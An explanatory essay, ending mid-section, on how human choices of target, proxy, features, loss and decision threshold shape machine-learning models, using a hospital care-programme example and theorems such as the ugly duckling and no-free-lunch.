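# Where human goals enter machine learning: choosing the problem, the target and the features

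## What people decide before a model is trained

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. In the most common form, supervised learning, the examples are past cases whose answers are already recorded. An email provider, for instance, might have a million old messages and a record of which ones users marked as spam. A learning program adjusts a formula until it reproduces those marks as closely as it can, and the provider then applies the finished formula, called the model, to new messages. The textbook section *Supervised Learning Foundations* defines the task by what the learner receives: input features, a target to predict, and examples that give a value for each feature and the target.

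In most projects, people decide what a model should predict, for which group of cases, and by what measure of error before the learning program runs. People often say that a model just finds what is maximally predictive. This is partly true, since nobody has to tell a modern spam filter which words to look for, but what counts as predictive depends on those three choices.

Problem formulation is the work of turning a loose aim into a task that a model can be trained on. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, illustrate it with hiring. An employer wants "good" employees, but its personnel records contain no direct measure of "good". The employer might settle on sales figures, which are easy to monitor, and train a model to predict applicants' sales. If it chose length of service instead, the same records would produce a different model.

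### One hospital, step by step

Suppose a hospital has 500 places in an extra-care programme, in which a nurse phones patients every week, arranges their appointments and checks their medicines. The hospital wants to offer the places to the patients who need them most, and it has the records of 40,000 patients to train a model on. Real health systems run programmes like this.

People have to choose the programme's aim. It could be to relieve illness by giving extra care to the neediest patients, but the finance director could as reasonably want to cut emergency admissions, which would favour patients whose next crisis a telephone call might prevent. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) catalogue the choices behind such systems in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, and point out that goals often conflict and that more data does not resolve this.

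Need is a construct, something people care about but often cannot observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply measurement theory from the social sciences to computing. They note that programmes like the hospital's are meant to reach the patients who will benefit most, and that the designers assume these are the patients with the greatest need. This assumption can be wrong, because a patient in the last weeks of an untreatable illness has great need but may gain little from a weekly call, while someone with badly managed diabetes may be less ill and gain far more. If the hospital chose benefit as its construct, it would want a model that estimates how much the programme helps each patient.

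No record contains need itself, so the hospital has to choose a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. Its value for one patient is that patient's label. Next year's cost of treatment is a convenient target because the billing department has it for everyone and sick people generally cost more to treat. Cost would then be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct, which here is need. The hospital could also count each patient's active chronic conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compares active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs as labels for the same patients. Cost and illness can rank patients differently. For example, someone who is ill but cannot take time off work to see a doctor may have low costs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in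 *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term label bias for cases where the recorded label differs from the construct systematically rather than at random. An audit found this problem in a widely used health-cost algorithm.

Google's *Framing an ML problem*, a course page for developers, discusses possible proxies for usefulness in an app that should recommend useful videos. Predicting clicks maximises clickbait, and predicting viewing time favours long videos. The page concludes that no proxy is perfect and that developers should pick the one with the fewest problems for their purpose.

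The hospital must also decide how far ahead to predict and whose records to train on. A twelve-month window would rank patients with long-running illnesses highest, whereas a thirty-day window would favour patients just home from surgery. The choice of records matters if the programme has already run for some years on doctors' referrals. Suppose that, of 100 patients with severe heart failure, 80 received the extra care and later cost an average of $10,000 each, while the 20 who did not receive it cost an average of $40,000. The average over all 100 is $16,000. A model trained on everybody would therefore rank these patients below a milder group that costs $20,000 each, and the hospital would withhold the care from them because the care had lowered their average cost. A model trained only on patients who did not receive the care would predict $40,000 for them.

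Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem decision dependency and state it in symbols. Let X be a patient's inputs, Y the recorded outcome, and Y(0) the outcome the patient would have had without the programme. Training on all patients estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among patients with inputs X, but the hospital wants E[Y(0) | X]. Training only on untreated patients estimates E[Y(0) | X] if two main conditions hold. Among patients with the same inputs, receiving the programme must be unrelated to how they would have fared without it, and the untreated patients must include some of every kind the model will score. The hospital's records cannot confirm that the doctors' referrals met the first condition, so somebody has to judge whether they did.

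People next choose the features, which are the inputs, or quantities computed from inputs, that the model uses to predict. Adding features can make a model less useful, contrary to the usual advice to include everything because a useless input does no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future medical cost on a synthetic version of real patient records. One used 150 predictors, including demographics and past spending, and the other used 128 that described only current health. At every programme size, the smaller model would have enrolled more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. This result depends on the gap between cost and need. The researchers also prove that more information generally helps when a label differs from the construct only by independent random noise. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models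 and its pilot application* describes a related case, a stroke model whose predictors included sinusitis and accidental injury, which are irrelevant to preventing strokes but are signs that a person uses a lot of medical care.

The learning program also needs an objective function, a formula that scores its guesses. Practitioners call it a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better. Two common losses are the absolute error, which is the distance between guess and truth, and the square of that distance. If nine of ten patients with identical inputs cost $1,000 each and the tenth costs $51,000, a program that minimises squared error will predict their mean, $6,000, while one that minimises absolute error will predict their median, $1,000. Another ten patients who cost $3,000 each would therefore rank below the first group under squared error but above it under absolute error,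 even though the records and the target are the same. *Supervised Learning Foundations* shows the same sensitivity by fitting a line to seven points on a graph. The line that minimises absolute error would stay where it is if the highest point rose from 7 to 107, but the line that minimises squared error moves whenever any point does. The hospital should decide whether a rare catastrophe counts for more than a steady moderate burden.

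Before it uses the model, the hospital tests it on records that it held back from training. If 2 per cent of patients have high need, a model that flags nobody is right 98 per cent of the time, so accuracy is a poor guide. The average error in dollars and the number of high-need patients among the 500 with the highest scores are both sensible measures, but each may favour a different model. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a common practice of scoring a model against one reasonable proxy as if it were the true outcome, and warns that the result can depend heavily on which proxy the team picked. Passi and Barocas note that when the held-back records have the same faulty labels as the training records, the test cannot reveal the fault.

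Finally, people decide how to use the score. The hospital could enrol the 500 patients with the highest scores, or everyone whose expected cost exceeds $30,000. If it uses a fixed threshold like that, it may do better to train a different model. In an example from Google's course, an app stores a video for quick access only if it is predicted to get at least 30 views. When the true number is 30, a model that predicts the number of views incurs the same loss for predicting 28 as for predicting 32, but a prediction of 28 leads the app to the wrong action. Google advises developers whose thresholds are fixed to have the model predict the category directly. People also choose which actions to consider. Mitchell and colleagues observe that models for pretrial release usually include only two options, release and detention, and leave out help such as transport to court or text-message reminders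 of the court date.

Real projects seldom follow these steps in order. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports cases of data scientists changing the target after they had begun modelling.

### Features made by hand and features learned

A patient's raw record is a long series of dated prescriptions, laboratory results and admissions. For a simple model, somebody has to turn it into a few useful numbers, such as emergency visits in the past six months or the trend in blood sugar. These numbers are called features, and the work people do to design and select them is called feature engineering. *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), described feature engineering as a way to use human ingenuity and prior knowledge to compensate for a weakness in the learning algorithms of the time. Those algorithms could not extract and organise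 the informative parts of the data. Feature engineering took up much of the effort in applied machine learning. Bengio and colleagues wanted algorithms to depend on it less, partly so that people could build new applications faster, but more importantly to make progress towards artificial intelligence, which they believed requires a machine that can work out the underlying factors behind raw sensory data for itself.

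Representation learning trains a model to compute its own features from raw data. A deep neural network passes the input through many layers, each of which computes new quantities from the layer below, and training adjusts the layers so that the last one predicts well. Bengio and colleagues reported that such a network had cut the error rate on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, from 26.1 to 15.3 per cent. These networks still rely on assumptions. The same review lists generic priors, which are assumptions about the world broad enough to suit many tasks, such as that similar inputs usually have similar outputs, or that moments close together in time usually belong to the same category. Such priors are a source of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. If the hospital adopted a deep network,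 its staff could stop designing summaries of the record, but they would still have to choose between cost and chronic conditions, between twelve months and thirty days, and between squared and absolute error.

### The practice, necessity and origin claims

The phrase about maximal prediction is appealing largely because models can learn their own features. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi imagines a network that has trained on old mammograms and learned to recognise markers of cancer that no doctor knows about. The network was not told what to look for in the tissue, but someone labelled the mammograms according to which women went on to develop breast cancer. Labels for cancers that proved fatal might have led it to different markers. In a stronger version of the phrase, investigators need no theory and can simply hand over their data. Andrews (2025), in *The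 Immortal Science of ML*, calls this the theory-free ideal and replies that any inference from data requires some prior concepts or theory.

People who object to the phrase may be making any of three claims. The practice claim is that people choose the target, the inputs and the measure of success in existing projects. The necessity claim is that learning cannot begin without choices that the data do not supply. The origin claim is that every goal a machine has traces back to human choices, so no goal is the machine's own.

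The practice, necessity and origin claims each need a different kind of evidence. An observer can check the practice claim by sitting with project teams and noting who picked the target. Such visits, however many, would not establish the necessity claim, because people may do out of habit what a machine could manage without them. The necessity claim needs a mathematical or conceptual argument. A successful one would show that something besides the data has to favour one generalisation over another, but not that a person supplied it, since animals also have inductive biases and theirs came from evolution. The origin claim needs a history of where a machine's goals came from, and also the philosophical premise that a goal that comes from somebody else cannot be one's own. That premise is open to doubt, since people get many of their goals from parents and teachers.

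Some analysts now ask a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text and code on request, to build a predictive model and let it choose the target. Zhang and Coston gave such requests to eleven LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the request contained no hint about decision dependency, none of the six older LLMs corrected for it in the health-care setting, and the five newer ones did so in 2 per cent of their responses. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 per cent of responses across the study's settings were correct. A human expert who reviews the work may not catch the error. Zhang and Coston cite a study in which expert analysts followed their LLM agents' randomly assigned preferences in 86 per cent of choices about matters such as outcome measures and target populations.

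If an analyst accepts a target that an LLM proposed, the practice claim is weaker for that project, because a person at most approved the choice. The necessity claim is unaffected, because the choice still came from somewhere other than the hospital's records. The origin claim depends on whether the LLM's tendency to propose the recorded outcome comes from the people who wrote its training text and the company that trained it, which counting analysts' decisions can't establish.

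## What the theorems show about learning without prior choices

The claim that learning cannot begin without choices that the data do not supply covers every possible learner, including those nobody has built. Suppose the hospital wanted to avoid choosing how to generalise. It could give each new patient the label of the most similar patient in its records, but besides the records, the computer would need some measure of how similar two patients are.

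### Similarity when every property counts equally

A natural measure of similarity is the number of properties that two things share. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe published a proof that this number is the same for every pair of distinguishable things if all properties count equally. He named it the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar by this measure as two swans.

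In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson sets out the proof in terms of predicates. A predicate is what remains of a sentence when a name is removed, such as "is white". Blumson counts two predicates as one if they necessarily apply to the same things. If the number of distinguishable objects is finite, each predicate can then be identified with the set of objects it applies to.

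In a world that contains only two ducklings, A and B, and a cygnet, C, a predicate can pick out any of eight groups: nobody, A alone, B alone, C alone, A and B, A and C, B and C, or all three. "Is yellow" might pick out A and B, while "hatched on a Monday" might pick out A and C. If we count one predicate per group, A and B share exactly two, the one for A and B and the one for all three. A and C also share two, as do B and C. By this count, the cygnet is as similar to each duckling as the ducklings are to each other.

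In general, to form a group that contains two particular objects out of n, one decides whether each of the other n − 2 objects is in or out, which gives 2^(n−2) groups. This number does not depend on what the two objects are like. Among ten objects, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 predicates. Blumson measures resemblance by dividing the number of predicates that two things share by the number that apply to at least one of them. Another 2^(n−2) predicates apply only to the first object and 2^(n−2) only to the second, so the resemblance between any two objects is one third.

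A short list of features does not make some patients more alike than others if the computer may add everything it can calculate from them. Suppose the hospital records only whether patients have diabetes and whether they were admitted last year. A patient with both agrees on one feature with a patient who only has diabetes, and on neither feature with a patient who has neither. From two yes-or-no features a computer can calculate 16 yes-or-no functions, such as "has exactly one of the two". Any two different kinds of patient agree on exactly eight of the 16, so the original difference in similarity came from counting two of the functions and ignoring the other 14.

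Many philosophers reply that most of these predicates are not genuine properties. "Is duckling A or the cygnet", for example, seems only to list two animals. But Quine (1969) argued that counting shared properties can explain similarity only if a property, unlike an arbitrary group, covers only things that are significantly similar, so the explanation already relies on the notion of similarity.

Blumson adds that several logical rules for excluding predicates fail. If only predicates that apply to something count, every pair still scores one third. If only the most specific predicates count, each thing has one and every pair scores zero. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a rule between these extremes, which excludes "either-or" properties but allows any two properties of a thing to combine into a joint one. If a tile is red and square, then red-and-square is also a property. But being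 red is logically the same as being either red or red-and-square. Since Armstrong allows no either-or properties, red and red-and-square would have to be a single property. The same reasoning applies to square, so red and square would be the same property, and no object could have more than one property.

Blumson's own solution is to give properties different weights. If the predicate for A and B has a weight of 4 and every other predicate has a weight of 1, the ducklings share a total of 5, and each duckling shares only 2 with the cygnet. Philosophers disagree about where such weights come from. Nelson Goodman took them to be degrees of importance to somebody, whereas David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others. If Lewis was right, some weights are correct whatever anyone thinks, but a learner would still need roughly those weights.

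A general rule can set the weights, so a person need not choose each one. In *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, Imafuku (2025) gives more weight to groups that a shorter computer program can generate. Some pairs of objects then count as more similar than others, but all pairs are equally similar again if every program has the same weight.

### Eight kinds of patient, five of them labelled

The ugly duckling theorem concerns learners that judge similarity by counting predicates. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued more broadly that any learner needs an inductive bias to go beyond its examples. He defined this bias, in words that Gordon and desJardins quote, as any basis for generalizing other than strict consistency with the examples.

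Suppose a hospital records three yes-or-no facts about each patient: whether they are over 65, whether they have diabetes and whether they were admitted last year. This gives eight kinds of patient. The hospital has labelled five kinds as high or low need, and in all five the need is high exactly when the patient was admitted last year. The three unlabelled kinds are patients who are only over 65, patients who only have diabetes, and patients who were only admitted last year.

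One learner extends the pattern and predicts low, low and high for these three kinds. Another predicts the opposite: high, high and low. Both agree with all five labels. The three missing labels have eight possible combinations, and the table shows how many predictions each learner gets right for each combination.

| Only over 65 | Only diabetes | Only admitted | Right, pattern extended | Right, opposite |
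|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 1 | 2 |
| High | High | Low | 0 | 3 |
| High | Low | High | 2 | 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1 | 2 |
| Low | High | High | 2 | 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 1 | 2 |
| Low | Low | High | 3 | 0 |
| Low | Low | Low | 2 | 1 |

Each learner gets 12 of 24 predictions right, or 50 per cent. The five known labels rule out 248 of the 256 ways to label all eight kinds, but each missing label is high in four of the eight ways that remain and low in the other four. Any other learner would therefore also get half its predictions right.

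This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, credit David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer with the general proof that every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all problems with two possible labels. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, draws a consequence for cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. An analyst trains each method on part of the data, tests it on the rest and keeps the one with the fewest errors. In "anti-cross-validation", the analyst keeps the one with the most errors. Wolpert proves that, loosely speaking, there are as many possible worlds in which anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation on unseen cases as worlds in which it does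 worse.

The result holds when the hospital counts every wrong label as equally bad, but Wolpert (1995) notes that under other losses, such as squared error, some algorithms do better than others on average. If high need counts as 1 and low need as 0, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 in every world. One that answers 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, because it is wrong by a full point half the time. The learner that always answers 0.5 has the lower average error, although it ignores the five labels and so has not generalised from them.

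The theorem also covers only cases that are absent from the training data. If new patients were equally likely to be of any of the eight kinds, a learner that memorised the five labels and guessed the rest would be right 81 per cent of the time on average. Memorising helps less when each record holds more facts. Thirty yes-or-no facts define more than a billion kinds of patient, and the hospital's 40,000 records could include fewer than 0.004 per cent of them.

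### Whether the average over all worlds matters

The 50 per cent figure gives every possible labelling the same weight. Goldblum and colleagues regard this as completely unlike the world in which people use machine learning. They explain why using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces a given string of data. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

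An average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over labellings with no pattern to find. With three yes-or-no facts, eight of the 256 possible labellings depend on at most one fact. With ten facts, only 22 do, and the total number of labellings has 309 digits. Goldblum and colleagues show that real datasets compress far too well to be random draws from all possible labellings. They conclude that the theorem has no direct relevance to how people should build models.

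Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a general preference for simplicity can often replace the expert who tailors a learner to each problem. Statisticians commonly fit a simple curve to a few data points and reserve complicated curves for large datasets. Goldblum and colleagues instead fit one very flexible curve at every sample size and add a penalty that rises steeply for its more complicated terms. This curve did at least as well as a simple one when data were scarce and as a complicated one when data were plentiful. They make a similar case for choosing between whole models by cross-validation. With 20,000 held-back examples, an analyst could compare 100 million models and pick the one with the lowest error. With more than 99 per cent probability, that model's error on further data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. Much of the work of picking a model by hand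 could in principle be automated.

This weakens the idea that every problem needs its own expert, but not Mitchell's argument, because a preference for simplicity is a bias in his sense. In the hospital example, it favours the learner that extends the pattern, even before the three missing labels are known. Goldblum and colleagues accept that learners need such preferences, but deny that the no-free-lunch theorem shows the preferences must differ from problem to problem.

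How simple a hypothesis seems also depends on the language used to state it. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later. "Green" seems the simpler hypothesis to an English speaker. But speakers of a language whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date and green otherwise) would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of the same dependence on language and proves a theorem that covers both.

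The choice of programming language usually matters less. In the bounds that Goldblum and colleagues derive, it contributes a constant divided by the number of examples, so its influence fades as the dataset grows. But emeralds examined before the date fit "green" and "grue" equally well, however many there are, so the choice between them has to rest on the language or some other preference.

### Guarantees relative to a set of rules

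Another reply is to accept the no-free-lunch theorem and identify what can still be guaranteed about a learner. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) describes the standard approach, in which the learner receives a set of candidate rules, called a hypothesis space, and picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the set is not too rich and the data are plentiful, with high probability every rule in it has a true error close to its training error. This holds whatever process generated the data, provided new cases come from the same process.

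Suppose the hospital considers 1,000 rules and tests each on its 40,000 patients. A simple bound that Goldblum and colleagues also use gives 99 per cent confidence that no rule's error rate on new patients exceeds its error rate on the records by more than 1.2 percentage points. The guarantee would hold even if need followed no pattern. In that case, all 1,000 rules would almost certainly be wrong on about half of the records, and the hospital would see that none of them predicted need.

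Cross-validation therefore has a justification that anti-cross-validation lacks. Choosing the rule with the fewest errors from a set brings the hospital close to the best rule in that set, while choosing the one with the most errors does not. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because the guarantee is only relative to the rules in the set. Baxter points out that the error cannot be small if the set contains no good rule.

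Wolpert warns that, even with such guarantees, a hospital cannot infer from a low training error, the amount of data and a narrow set of rules alone that its chosen rule will probably do well on unseen kinds of patient. In a world without patterns, a narrow set would hardly ever contain a rule that fitted 40,000 records, and any such fit would be luck. The hospital can treat a good fit as evidence of a real pattern only if it assumes that patternless worlds are not overwhelmingly likely.

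### Whether more data could supply the preference

Most hospitals have far more raw records than labelled ones, so it would help if a network could work out from the raw records alone which underlying factors produced them. Bengio and colleagues hoped representation learning would achieve this. Researchers call it disentanglement when each learned feature corresponds to one factor. Locatello and co-authors proved in 2019 that unlabelled data cannot guarantee disentanglement without further assumptions about the model and the data.

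Suppose two factors shape a patient's record. One is the severity of illness, s, and the other is the patient's readiness to see a doctor, r. They are independent of each other, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now define two mixtures:

u = (s + r)/√2 and v = (s − r)/√2

The mixtures are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. Since s = (u + v)/√2 and r = (u − v)/√2, anything you can calculate from s and r you can also calculate from u and v. The raw records are therefore exactly as likely under a description in terms of u and v as under the true one, however many records there are.

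Someone who is very ill but avoids doctors might have s = 2 and r = −2, which gives u = 0. An average patient, with s = 0 and r = 0, also has u = 0. A hospital that took u for severity would rate the two as equally ill. Other wrong descriptions are possible too, because u and v result from rotating s and r by 45 degrees, and every other angle gives another pair. The same problem arises with factors that do not follow a bell curve, because they can be stretched until they do, rotated and then stretched back.

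A network can still learn useful features without labels. Together, u and v contain all the information in s and r, and a model that later receives labels could predict severity from either pair. The proof also allows the factors to combine in any way. If the hospital knew that its records were weighted sums of factors that do not follow a bell curve, it could recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. It could also ask doctors to rate how severely ill some patients are. Either way, it would add information that the unlabelled records do not contain.

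Labels from other tasks are another possible source. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, worried that a learner with a fixed concept language could never learn a concept that the language cannot express. They proposed a framework in which the learner extends its own language, using several sources of knowledge to recommend the extensions.

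Baxter describes mathematically how a learner could acquire its bias from experience. The learner receives a family of hypothesis spaces instead of just one, and draws n tasks, with m examples of each, from an environment of related tasks. In handwriting recognition, one task might be to distinguish the letter A from all other characters, and another to do the same for B. For each space, the learner finds the best rule for each task and averages the errors of these rules. It then keeps the space with the lowest average. A space whose rules first straighten, resize and centre each image would do well, because these steps help with every character.

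Baxter proves that if n and m are large enough, with high probability every space's average error on new tasks from the environment will exceed its average error on the training tasks by at most a small margin. A space that worked well on the training tasks will therefore probably contain good rules for characters the learner has never seen. For a margin of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 130,000 tasks even for the simplest possible family of spaces. That many tasks are sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer. Baxter reports an earlier experiment in which a measure of similarity learned from 400 Japanese characters worked on 2,600 others.

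The theory also explains that related tasks help because the examples needed to find good features are spread across them. When the bias consists of features computed by a neural network, the number of examples required for each of n tasks grows in proportion to a + b/n. The term a is the number a learner would need if it already had the right features, and b measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. Ignoring a constant factor, if a is 100 and b is 10,000, a single task needs 10,100 examples, while each of 100 related tasks needs only 200.

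Baxter's learner chooses its own features, so its designers have less to supply, but it still depends on the family of hypothesis spaces, the loss and the environment from which the tasks come. Suppose the hospital trained one network to predict 100 different billing outcomes and another to predict 100 diagnoses from laboratory tests. Each network would learn features suited to its own tasks, so whoever chose the tasks would indirectly choose the features. Baxter's guarantee would cover only the average error on new tasks from the same environment. If the best available rules had an average error of 5 per cent, as many as a quarter of the tasks could have an error of 20 per cent or more.

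### From a preference to a person

The theorems do not show that a human being must make the choice. In the example with eight kinds of patient, the arithmetic is the same whether a doctor told the learner to extend the pattern, a coin toss settled it or the learner's design happened to favour it. People sometimes draw that conclusion from results like these, however. The pattern-recognition site 37steps, for example, observes that any given set of features biases the learner and infers that somebody with a good idea of which features to choose is needed.

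Learning systems often have preferences that nobody chose. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, note that a system's preference among functions is sometimes implicit and unintended by its designer. It can come from the method that adjusts the network during training, which an engineer might have picked for its speed. Goldblum and colleagues found a preference for simple sequences even in untrained language models with random weights.

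A learner needs a preference that suits the world it is in. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert argues that anyone who uses a method of generalising in the real world implicitly makes an assumption about the physical universe. Whether that assumption is true does not depend on who made it or whether they knew they were making it.

The necessity claim is therefore sound if "learning" means going beyond the examples and "choices" means any preferences that the data do not supply. A program that only stores the examples needs no such preferences. None of these theorems shows that the preferences must come from decisions somebody made. Most of the theorems also start from a task that already exists, so they do not cover a large part of the hospital's work. The example with eight kinds of patient began with a column of labels, five of them filled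 in, and a rule that counted mistakes. The proof does not help decide whether that column should have recorded illness or cost.

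## What "maximally predictive" leaves unstated

People who call a model "maximally predictive" usually take its task as given, as the theorems do. The phrase is incomplete until they specify what the model predicts, about whom, from which inputs and over what period, and how they measure its error. Changing any of these can change which model is best.

RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, estimates whether people will reoffend after their release. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), a person counts as reoffending only if, within five years of release, a court sentences them to prison and they enter prison to serve that sentence. A return to prison is not enough, because courts are slow and some people go back for crimes they committed before their first term. The inputs are 43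 facts about the person, such as their level of education and their age when their criminal activity began.

The five-year period also limits whose records a model can learn from. Singh and Castillo tested their new models on people released in 2019. They knew which people released between 2015 and 2018 had already reoffended, but could not yet confirm that the others would stay out of prison for five years. They therefore trained on everyone released from 2010 to 2014 and on only the reoffenders from the later years. About 55 per cent of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29 per cent in the test data. A one-year period would have given them complete labels up to 2018, but the models would then have predicted reoffending within one year instead of five.

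The measure of error matters as much. Singh and Castillo compared RisCanvi with CatBoost, a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
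| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |

RisCanvi is more predictive than CatBoost when measured by accuracy, but less predictive when measured by balanced accuracy. A rule that cleared everybody would have been correct about 71 per cent of the time, almost as often as RisCanvi.

### The best guess under different penalties

Suppose the hospital has chosen next year's cost as its target, Y, and has collected some inputs, X. Patients with identical inputs will still cost different amounts, and the model has to give one number, c, for all of them. Under squared error,

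average of (Y − c)² = variance of Y + (mean of Y − c)²

The variance does not depend on c, so the best choice of c is the conditional mean, E[Y | X]. People often call it the best predictor without adding that it is best under squared error.

Under absolute error, raising the guess by a dollar adds a dollar of error for every patient who costs less than the guess and removes a dollar for every patient who costs more. The total error is lowest when equal numbers of patients cost more and less than the guess, so the best guess is the median.

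If guessing too low and guessing too high are not equally bad, the best guess is a quantile other than the median. A quantile is a value that a given share of cases fall at or below. Suppose the hospital's pharmacy orders a drug that spoils overnight. On ten similar days it needed 1 dose, 2 doses and so on up to 10. A leftover dose wastes $10, and a missing dose costs $30 to fetch by courier. The mean demand is 5.5 doses, but the cheapest order is 8, which costs an average of $37 a day, compared with $45 for an order of 6. The pharmacy needs an eighth dose on three days in ten, and a 30 per cent chance of saving $30 is worth more than a 70 per cent chance of wasting $10. It needs a ninth on only two days in ten, so ordering one would waste more on average than it saved.

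In general, if each unit a guess is too low costs u and each unit it is too high costs o, the best guess is the quantile at u/(u + o). For the pharmacy this is 30/40, or 75 per cent. More records would improve the estimate of demand, but they would not close the gap between the mean and the best order, which comes from the costs of the two errors.

### From a probability to a decision

Often the hospital needs a yes or a no. Suppose a patient has a probability p of high need. If the hospital enrols patients like this one, a share 1 − p of them will be false alarms, each of which costs C_FP. If it turns them away, a share p will be misses, each of which costs C_FN. Enrolling is cheaper on average when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which is the same as

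p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. Among 100 patients who each have a 30 per cent chance of high need, enrolling everyone does 70 units of expected harm and enrolling no one does 120. If each patient has a 10 per cent chance, the totals are 90 and 40. A hospital that uses a threshold of 0.5, the default in many programs, in effect treats a miss as exactly as bad as a false alarm.

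Which of the two Catalan models is better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Per 1,000 people released, RisCanvi would produce about 37 false alarms and 244 misses, and CatBoost about 331 false alarms and 35 misses. CatBoost is the better choice if a miss is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm; otherwise RisCanvi is. No one can work out from the prison records how many months of needless detention are as bad as one new crime.

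The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, that correct decisions cost nothing and that each kind of error costs the same for everyone. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives such fixed costs as an example of the assumptions under which one threshold is optimal for every group. If the hospital has only 500 places, that limit sets the threshold, and the costs matter when someone decides how many places to fund.

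Philosophers argued over the same trade-off in the 1950s, about science in general. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we would demand far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. In terms of the formula, if wrongly accepting the drug hypothesis is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the scientist should accept it only if its probability is above 0.999. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work as scientists.

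Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. One of his examples was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician treating children and a veterinarian treating animals need different levels of confidence that it is safe. They could both use the same probability, but no single verdict could suit both. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it.

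The use of RisCanvi partly fits both Jeffrey's account and Rudner's. Singh and Castillo report that Spanish law requires a "probability judgment" about a person's future behaviour as release approaches, to inform decisions on conditional release. That is close to Jeffrey's division of labour. But RisCanvi also uses thresholds to sort people into low, medium and high risk based on its estimates, and whoever set those thresholds made the kind of judgement Rudner described.

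Jeffrey's reply works well for the threshold. A hospital can train a model to output probabilities and let its managers choose the cutoff later, or change it when budgets change. But someone still has to choose which outcome the model predicts and how to measure its error. Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 100, and nothing in the records distinguishes those who have it. One model gives every patient a probability of 0.1 per cent and another gives every patient 3 per cent. The first model does better on squared error because 0.1 is closer to the true rate of 1 per cent. The second does better on logarithmic loss, another standard choice, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. A model that gave every patient exactly 1 per cent would beat both on either measure, so the choice of measure matters because real models are imperfect.

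### When a new feature improves the wrong prediction

Unlike the earlier targets, the target in criminal justice is usually a proxy for what people care about. Many tools predict arrests because nobody can record crimes that go unnoticed. Singh and Castillo object that an arrest is not a conviction, and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where the police concentrated on certain areas and Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than white people who did the same.

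The usual advice is to include everything. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024), Julian Nyarko explains that if sunspots, shoe size or the price of coffee predict reoffending, researchers add them to the model. In a study he co-authored, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built a small mathematical model of arrests to show how extra features can do harm.

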